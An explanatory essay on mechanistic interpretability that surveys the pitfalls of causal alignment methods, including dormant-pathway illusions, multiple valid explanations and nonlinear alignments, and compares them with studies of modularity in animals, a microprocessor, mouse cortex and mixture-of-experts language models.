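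In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10, then searched each of its 12 layers for components that played the role of x, of x + y, and so on. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, trains a set of directions so that swapping activations along them gives the outputs the algorithm predicts.

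In GPT-2, x, y and z could be found separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the total remained. In between, only the total fitted perfectly. The total fits at every layer, but this is trivial, because saying that something in a layer carries the answer doesn't explain how the model computes it. Among the partial sums, x + y fitted better than y + z or x + z, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use x, but not z, when it processes y.

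Pîslar and colleagues note that an algorithm with a score of 70% could be right about most inputs, or it could be a completely misleading account that often gives the right output. They suggest dividing the inputs among several algorithms and assigning the rest to the trivial one. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, the single algorithms they report each accounted for about half of the inputs or fewer without error, while one combination accounted for 88%.

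The procedure assigns inputs to algorithms based on which swaps worked. Because it chooses these groups after the results are known, they are weak evidence that the model switches between algorithms.

### An answer through a dormant pathway

Distributed alignment search can also find a direction that passes every swap although the network doesn't use it. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the network computes

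output = third neuron − 2 × second neuron.

The output is therefore always x. The first neuron has no connection to the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but normally doesn't, here because it always holds 0. Only the third neuron normally affects the output.

Patching along a direction v of length 1 changes the base activations b to

b + (v · s − v · b)v,

where s stands for the source activations. Let v be (1, −1, 0)/√2, a mixture of the first two neurons, and patch from the input 5 into the input 1. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, −2, 1), so the output becomes 1 + 4 = 5, as if v carried the input. This works for any two inputs, so the score is 100%. The first neuron supplies the information about the source, and the patch uses it to give the second neuron a value that it never has in an ordinary run. Replacing both neurons completely gives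 (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit send a signal about which name's position to avoid. Makelov and colleagues searched for a single direction that carries this signal. They looked in the MLP in layer 8, which seems to play little part in the task, and in the running total after layer 8. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference when they patched in the opposite signal. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

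| Place | Direction found by the search | Only the part of that direction that later steps can read | Everything at that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8.0% |
| Running total after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Patching the direction in the MLP has a large effect, which mostly disappears when the patch leaves out the part of the direction that can't affect later steps. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. When Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP random weights, the search found a direction with an even larger effect, so the search's success depends more on the MLP's position in the model than on what the MLP has learned.

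They found such directions for stored facts too, and proved that for each patch, some rank-one edit to the MLP's weights gives the same output at the patched token. This could explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in layers where tracing hadn't found them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this notion of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues (who also include Geiger) trained and evaluated their directions. They point out that researchers can still use such a direction to predict and control the output. That is true even in the three-neuron network, but it doesn't make the direction part of how the network normally computes its answer.

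Makelov and colleagues still recommend the method, but they advise using it on the running total, which all the information has to pass through, and checking more than the final output. The direction they found there passed a further test, because only the S-inhibition heads, out of all the heads and MLPs, wrote different values to it depending on which name came first.

### Thousands of perfect explanations

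A network may also have several explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for them in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, such as

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b),

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

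The two formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates that fitted their activations. Each circuit could be labelled in about 536 ways on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in all. Next they worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could implement its parts. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

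A simpler network shows how one neuron can have two labels. Its hidden neurons are m = a + b and n = ReLU(a + b − 0.5), and its output is 3m − 4n.

| Inputs that are on | m | n | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, m is an OR gate, and with a cut-off of 1.5 it is an AND gate. Other cut-offs likewise make n either an OR gate or an AND gate. Someone who only watches the network run could therefore call m the OR gate and n the AND gate, or the reverse, and either way explain every output as "OR but not AND".

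A swap can decide between the two labellings. If m takes its value from a run with both inputs on, while n keeps its value from a run with neither on, the output is 6, which counts as 1 if the threshold is 0.5. Under the first labelling, the output should be 1, because OR is now on and AND is off. Under the second, it should be 0. Interchange interventions are therefore a stricter test than watching activations, but all 159 alignments had passed this stricter test.

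The number of explanations rises quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that started with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

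These numbers somewhat overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network could run it twice, just as a cell can have two genes that do the same job. They also accepted any circuit that worked with everything else removed, a test that the six-piece explanation of "her" passed before failing a harder one. But neither point explains how two different algorithms could both align perfectly with one network.

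One reply is that the explanation needn't be unique if it helps predict and control the network. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer the network, but not for someone who wants to know which steps it takes. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and justify anything it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough, because having one extra neuron is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

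### When the alignment does the computing

A very flexible alignment can make the test meaningless. Suppose a layer only holds two on-off inputs, a and b, and later layers compute their XOR. An alignment could relabel each pair of activations as the value of a and the final answer, a XOR b.

| Activations (a, b) | New labels (a, answer) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
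| (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1), swapping the second label changes the base's labels from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which correspond to the activations (1, 0). The later layers then output 1, the source's answer. All 16 possible swaps work. By this test the layer already contains the answer, even though the network hasn't computed anything yet, because the alignment computes the XOR.

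Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, an alignment of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear alignments, which can't compute XOR. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses distributed alignment search to study how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts such as months. But a linear alignment will miss anything the model stores nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues consider the restriction too strong and cite small recurrent networks with "onion" representations, which encode information in the size of an activation vector rather than its direction. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh an alignment's accuracy against its complexity once the restriction is lifted.

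Even a linear alignment can make it look as if a network has computed a variable when it hasn't. Suppose that a layer holds x, y and z in three separate neurons and that the next step adds them all. If we replace the projection of (1, 2, 3) onto the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with that of (4, 5, 6), the activations become (4, 5, 3). The output is then 12, which matches the result of swapping S in an algorithm that computes S = x + y and then adds z, although the network has not yet added x and y at this layer. The swap is good evidence that later steps depend on x + y, but not that an earlier step has computed it.

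### Two inputs that are always equal

The choice of inputs can mislead researchers even when the alignment is simple. A LessWrong post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, imagines a model with two inputs that always have the same value. In a simple version, the model copies the first input to its output and ignores the second. An algorithm that copies the second input and ignores the first will agree with the model on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and on every swap between them. But its output depends on the wrong input, so it is incorrect on (0, 1).

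One commenter suggested adding a condition to the explanation, that the two inputs are equal. The post's author replied that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the algorithm a good account of how the model works. That seems right, since the model still does not use its second input when the two are equal.

With a model this small, a researcher can try (0, 1). In a language model, it can be hard to know which properties of the prompts always occur together, or to write natural prompts that separate them. Forcing activations into unusual combinations can instead activate components that are normally inactive, as patching did with the dormant neuron.

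### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that an explanation belongs to the field only if it meets four conditions:

- *Model-level*: it concerns the network itself rather than a larger system, such as a chatbot with search tools.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that exist in the network, not just to convenient fictions.
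- *Causal-mechanistic*: it follows a continuous chain of causes from input to output, without gaps.
- *Falsifiable*: evidence could show that it is wrong.

They also want an explanation to have *explanatory faithfulness*, which is close to mechanistic faithfulness. The values the explanation gives for each layer should closely match the model's activations on a stated dataset.

Under these conditions, a list of attention heads ranked by average effect isn't yet an explanation, because it has no chain from input to output. The transcoder that replaced a two-step Boolean calculation with a lookup table also fails them, because no part of it matches the model's middle step.

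Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't settle which components an explanation should use. They make no commitment about how a network represents features, so heads, directions and pieces of weights could all appear in a valid explanation. Each of the 159 alignments for XOR refers to real neurons, describes causal steps and could have failed its tests. In the puzzle about equal inputs, both algorithms match the model's activations on the stated data. Requiring a real causal chain favours the correct one, but only an intervention outside that data could show which algorithm is correct.

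Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, removing that information must harm the model's performance, and patching in different information must make the model respond, in a predictable way, as if it had received a different input. The misleading direction in the three-neuron network meets all three criteria. It carries x, and patching it makes the network respond to the wrong input. Removing it from the activations (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, 0.5, 1), so the output falls from 1 to 0. To find the mistake, a researcher has to examine the neurons that make up the direction and discover that the one carrying the information has no route to the output.

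The two philosophers argue that a model has one ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structure. But they say the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts that person already has, what the explanation is for and how precise it needs to be. For example, on the task with 64 logical expressions, every algorithm that Pîslar and colleagues compared could account for all the inputs at an accuracy of 80%. Someone satisfied with that accuracy would have no reason to prefer one algorithm's variables to another's.

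## Modules in animals, a microprocessor and neural networks

A variable in an algorithm may correspond to a group of neurons, so researchers also need a reason for grouping particular parts together. Biologists faced this problem long before neural network researchers did. They call such a group a module, but they define the word in several ways, and different definitions can pick out different modules in the same animal.

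### Traits that vary together and parts that work together

A *variational module* is a set of traits that vary together across a population and fairly independently of other traits. To find one, a biologist measures many animals and looks for groups of highly correlated traits. A *functional module* is a set of parts that act together to perform a physiological function. A *developmental module* is a part of the embryo, or a chain of signals, that works largely independently of the rest. Variational modules are statistical groupings, while functional and developmental modules are mechanistic.

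A correlation between traits can be measured without changing anything, so it isn't an average effect. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses a definition closer to the idea of an intervention, in which an organism is modular in the variational sense if most mutations affect only a few of its important traits. Variational and functional modules often coincide for molecules, since a protein has its own function and its own gene, but not for organs, which don't have their own separate parts of the genome.

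The beaks of Darwin's finches show how the match can vary even between closely related species. The gene *BMP4* helps control how deep a beak grows, and a separate pathway involving the protein calmodulin helps control its length. Biologists have measured the *genetic correlation* between depth and length, which is 0 if the inherited variation in the two traits is unrelated and 1 if it is perfectly correlated.

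| Species | Genetic correlation between beak length and depth |
|---|---|
| Large cactus finch | 0.20 |
| Cactus finch | 0.48 |
| Medium ground finch | 0.80 |

In the large cactus finch, beak length and depth vary fairly independently, as we would expect if they develop through separate pathways. In the medium ground finch, they look like parts of a single module. One possible reason is interbreeding. If one species has longer and deeper beaks than another, a hybrid's descendants can inherit the variants for length and depth together, even though those variants act through different pathways.

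In many animals, an upper arm and a thigh do different jobs but grow through many of the same developmental pathways. An upper arm and a forearm work together in the same limb. Both kinds of relationship affect how bones vary. In macaques, correlations between corresponding bones of the two limbs, and between bones of the same limb, range from 0.31 to 0.50, so the bones don't fall into a single set of separate groups. Young and Hallgrímsson (2005), in *Serial Homology and the Evolution of Mammalian Limb Covariation Structure*, compared several mammals and found that the forelimbs and hindlimbs of bats, and to some extent gibbons, vary together less than those of four-footed species. They suggest that selection for more specialised limbs reduced the developmental influences that the limbs share.

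Traits can also form clear variational modules when no separate developmental modules exist, as Mitteroecker (2009), in *The developmental basis of variational modularity*, points out. Suppose that one factor, u, affects only the size of the jaw bones, and an independent factor, v, affects only the bones around the brain. Bones in the same group will vary together, and the two groups will be uncorrelated. But the same pattern can arise from two independent factors that each affect the whole skull. If g enlarges every bone, while h enlarges the jaw and shrinks the braincase, then

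jaw = g + h, braincase = g − h,

and the correlation between the two is

(variance of g − variance of h) / (variance of g + variance of h).

The correlation is zero when g and h vary equally. If g becomes three times as variable as h, the correlation rises to 0.5, although the skull still develops in the same way. Measuring more skulls from the original population wouldn't help a biologist choose between the two accounts, but changing one factor would, because u changes only the jaw and g changes everything. *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* similarly notes that variational modules don't explain the sources of the variation used to identify them.

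### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

Biologists rarely know an animal's modules in advance, so they can't easily check whether their methods find the right ones. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran this check on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the behaviours of an animal.

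"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled each transistor in a simulated chip in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the game running on the chip still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published numbers add up to one more than the number of transistors on the chip.)

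The chip's transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, and any program can use these circuits. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from the second row that the chip has some transistors for *Donkey Kong* and others for *Space Invaders*.

Whether a transistor seems specific to a game depends on which games the researcher tries. Suppose a transistor matters only for an instruction that 10% of games use before drawing their first picture. The chance that exactly one of three randomly chosen games uses it is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 24%. The transistor would then look specific to that game. The measurement would be correct for those three games, but it would describe the transistor's function poorly, because removing the transistor would break about ten games in a hundred.

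The chip's real modules are well known. One fetches the next instruction from memory, and another decodes it into signals that switch other parts on and off. Registers hold small amounts of data, and an arithmetic logic unit performs operations such as addition. These modules contain smaller ones. For example, the arithmetic unit contains an adder built from one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

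Jonas and Kording tried several other standard methods from neuroscience, but none recovered this organisation.

| Method | What it found | How this compares with the design |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors in one region by their connections | Several types, including one that stores data | The groups reflect some real circuitry, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strong relationships | None of the five transistors shown is directly involved in brightness |
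| Test whether past activity in one region predicts later activity in another | The registers influence the accumulator, which holds results | This is true, but the method missed the reverse influence in *Pitfall* |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switches between reading and writing | The signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

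The prediction method came closest to describing how modules interact. But the researchers had chosen the regions using their knowledge of the chip, so the method didn't have to discover the modules.

Interventions may still be useful for finding modules despite these failures. The test recorded only whether a picture appeared, and starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would reveal more if the chip repeated a single mathematical operation. A researcher who suspected that the chip contained an adder could also test for one. Brains differ from the chip in many ways, but their far greater redundancy makes single removals harder to interpret.

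### Silencing one side of the brain, then both

Experiments on mice came closer to this ideal, because researchers could compare different interventions on a single task. The mice had to remember which way to move and wait before doing so. During the wait, neurons in a motor planning area on both sides of the brain showed activity that predicted the coming movement. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence this area briefly on one side or both.

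Hu and colleagues use this work to distinguish what components do from how they are organised. Finding the plan on both sides doesn't show whether either side needs the other. Several arrangements are possible, and they predict different results.

| How the area might work | After silencing one side | After silencing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps the plan without affecting the other | The silenced side doesn't recover | Neither side recovers |
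| Each side needs the other | Neither side recovers | Neither side recovers |
| Each side can keep the plan and restore it in the other | The silenced side recovers | Neither side recovers |
| Another area restores the plan in both | The silenced side recovers | Both sides recover |

Li and colleagues found that activity recovered after they silenced one side but not after they silenced both. Only the third of these four arrangements predicts both results, and neither experiment alone would have identified it.

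In another test, researchers cut the bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres. Each side could still maintain its activity alone, but when the researchers silenced one side, it no longer recovered, according to Janelia/HHMI's *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016). The two sides are therefore modules that can work separately and correct each other when connected.

After the laser interrupted it, the activity caught up with where it would have been otherwise. Existing models had predicted a delay instead, as Janelia/HHMI describes. For example, if activity that normally climbs steadily from 0 to 10 during the wait were interrupted at 4, a circuit that had only paused would resume from 4 and stay behind schedule. Because the real activity caught up, the missing information must have come from somewhere that had kept going.

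Silencing only one side would have underestimated how much the area matters, because the other side can compensate, just as a redundant gene can when its partner is knocked out. In a follow-up, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) found that mice made the right choice in 83.9% of normal trials and 77.3% of trials in which one side was silenced.

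The follow-up also showed that modules can differ between mice. Chen and colleagues recorded from both sides at once in 39 mice, which used their whiskers to locate a pole and later licked left or right to report its position. They defined the modularity of one side as the share of its choice-related activity that remained while the other side was silent. If neurons normally fire 4 more spikes per second before one choice than before the other, and this difference falls to 3 when the opposite side is silent, the modularity is 0.75.

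In some mice, both sides kept most of this activity. In others, silencing the left side abolished it on the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. The mice felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals to the left side of the brain. When the researchers trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right side tended to drive the left instead, so the organisation depended partly on the task.

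By the end of the wait, choice-related activity had recovered to 2.24 spikes per second on average, 78% of its normal level, but recovery varied between mice. It was strongest in mice with two highly modular sides, and activity didn't recover in the most asymmetric mice when the researchers silenced the dominant side. How well the undisturbed side could work alone was a good predictor of whether the plan would return.

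### Grouping artificial neurons by their connections

Researchers who study neural networks can read every connection directly, so an obvious way to look for modules is to find groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones outside it. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers using only their weights. They treated each neuron as a point in a graph and the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, as the strength of a connection. An algorithm divided the neurons into 12 groups, and the researchers scored the division by its *normalised cut*, the sum over all groups of

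weight of connections leaving the group / total connection weight of the group's neurons.

The denominator counts each connection inside the group twice, once for each neuron it joins. Suppose a network has two groups, with a total weight of 4 inside each and 2 between them. Each group contributes 2/(4 + 4 + 2) = 0.2, for a score of 0.4. If shuffling the weights leaves 2.5 inside each group and puts 5 between them, the score rises to 1. Lower scores mean a more modular network.

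Trained networks usually scored lower than untrained ones. Filan and colleagues also compared the trained networks with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer, because a network with a few very large weights can look modular by accident. Six large image classifiers were more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks varied with the training method.

A network can be more modular than a shuffled copy of itself without being very modular. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on the same approach, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

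To test whether these groups reflected separate jobs, Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version, the two digits always matched and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits were different and chosen at random, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. They expected the addition task to encourage separate groups for the two halves of the image. The addition networks were more modular than the naming networks when each was compared with its own shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms.

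Strong connections can also be a misleading guide to function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same, but it changes the strengths of the neuron's connections, which could move it into another group.

A working circuit also needn't be well separated from the rest of a network. The circuit for closing quotation marks in the weight-sparse models has 9 internal connections and 41 leading out. If all the connections were equally strong, its share of the normalised cut would be 41/(18 + 41), or about 0.69, far above the 0.2 in the example. An algorithm that looks for dense groups could easily miss it. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which two connected parts of a network specialised in different jobs when there were few connections between them, but even a moderate number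 of connections entangled their functions.

### Grouping neurons by activity

*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) groups neurons by how similar they are instead of by their weights. It scores a grouping by the share of the total similarity that falls within groups, minus the share expected by chance. For example, if two equal groups contain 70% of the similarity and 50% is expected by chance, the score is 0.2.

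Grouping neurons by similar activity can give different groups from grouping them by connection strength. Two neurons in the same layer may both respond to capital letters, so they are active together, although neither connects directly to the other. If one helps the model recognise names and the other helps it recognise the start of a sentence, removing each would damage a different task. A neuron that switches another off has a strong connection to it, but the two are rarely active together.

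### Are experts modules?

Engineers build some divisions into language models. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many small MLPs, called *experts*, replace a layer's single MLP, and a *router* sends each token to a few of them. Engineers normally fix only the boundaries between experts, and training determines what each one does, so despite the name, an expert need not specialize in a subject such as mathematics or medicine.

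Researchers appear to disagree about whether experts specialise in subjects. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a report on a set of Russian language models, measures how often each expert processes a text's tokens. Grouping texts with similar frequencies largely separates them by subject. But *RouterInterp* (2026) compares each text source's share of an expert's tokens with its share of all tokens, and finds that most experts show little preference for any source. It suggests that each expert may cover many small, unrelated topics spread across broad subjects.

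Both findings could be true of the same model. Suppose two kinds of text differ by only 0.3 standard deviations in how much they use each of 100 experts. No single expert would separate them well. But if usage varied independently across experts, combining all 100 would give a difference of 0.3 × √100 = 3 standard deviations, enough to classify about 93% of texts correctly. A text's subject would be easy to identify from the experts as a group, even though none of them specialised in it.

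An expert's function may also differ from what its input suggests. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) separately measures which tokens the router sends to an expert and which words the expert's output makes more likely. By this standard, an expert in medicine should both receive medical text and make medical words more likely.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tried to resolve the disagreement by looking at individual neurons inside the experts of six models. For each token, they measured the size of a neuron's contribution:

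router's weight for the expert × size of the neuron's activation × length of the vector it writes.

They then scored each neuron by squaring these contributions, adding the squares over all the tokens from one subject, and taking the square root. For example, contributions of 3 and 4 on two tokens give a score of 5. In each layer, they selected the 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores for each subject and kind of task.

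Two samples of text from the same category shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different categories. Random sets would share about 6%. The categories reflect format as well as subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended writing on the same subject or in the same language, the overlap averaged about 35%, well below the 61–67% for samples in the same format.

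The neurons for a subject category are concentrated in a minority of experts. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons selected for only one category and found that 13–23% of the experts in a layer held 66–83% of that category's neurons. These experts also contained neurons for other categories. The router tended to send text to experts that were rich in neurons for the text's category, with a median correlation of 0.37 to 0.67 depending on the model.

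Part of that agreement is built into the method, because a neuron can score highly only if the router often uses its expert. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted for how often each expert was used, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38, so the groupings still agree, but only loosely. The selected neurons also overlapped by 22–40 percentage points more than we would expect from the number in each expert alone, so a list of the experts that matter for a subject leaves out much of the detail.

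Zhou and colleagues found that during the main phase of training, the importance ranking of experts stayed comparatively stable while the ranking of the neurons inside them kept shifting. Later training, which adapts a model for its users, changed the neuron rankings very little.

The neuron scores are useful for making models smaller. With a quarter of their experts' neurons removed, the six models kept 91–98% of their original performance on average. In one of them, removing neurons across all the experts worked about 3 percentage points better than a method that removes whole experts. But a neuron's score measures the size of its contribution, which can differ from its effect because large contributions can cancel out. Zhou and colleagues also removed the top neurons for particular subjects and report that the models relied on them. That makes these neurons causally relevant, but they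 could still do many different jobs, just as the transistors that *Donkey Kong* needs belong to several parts of the chip.
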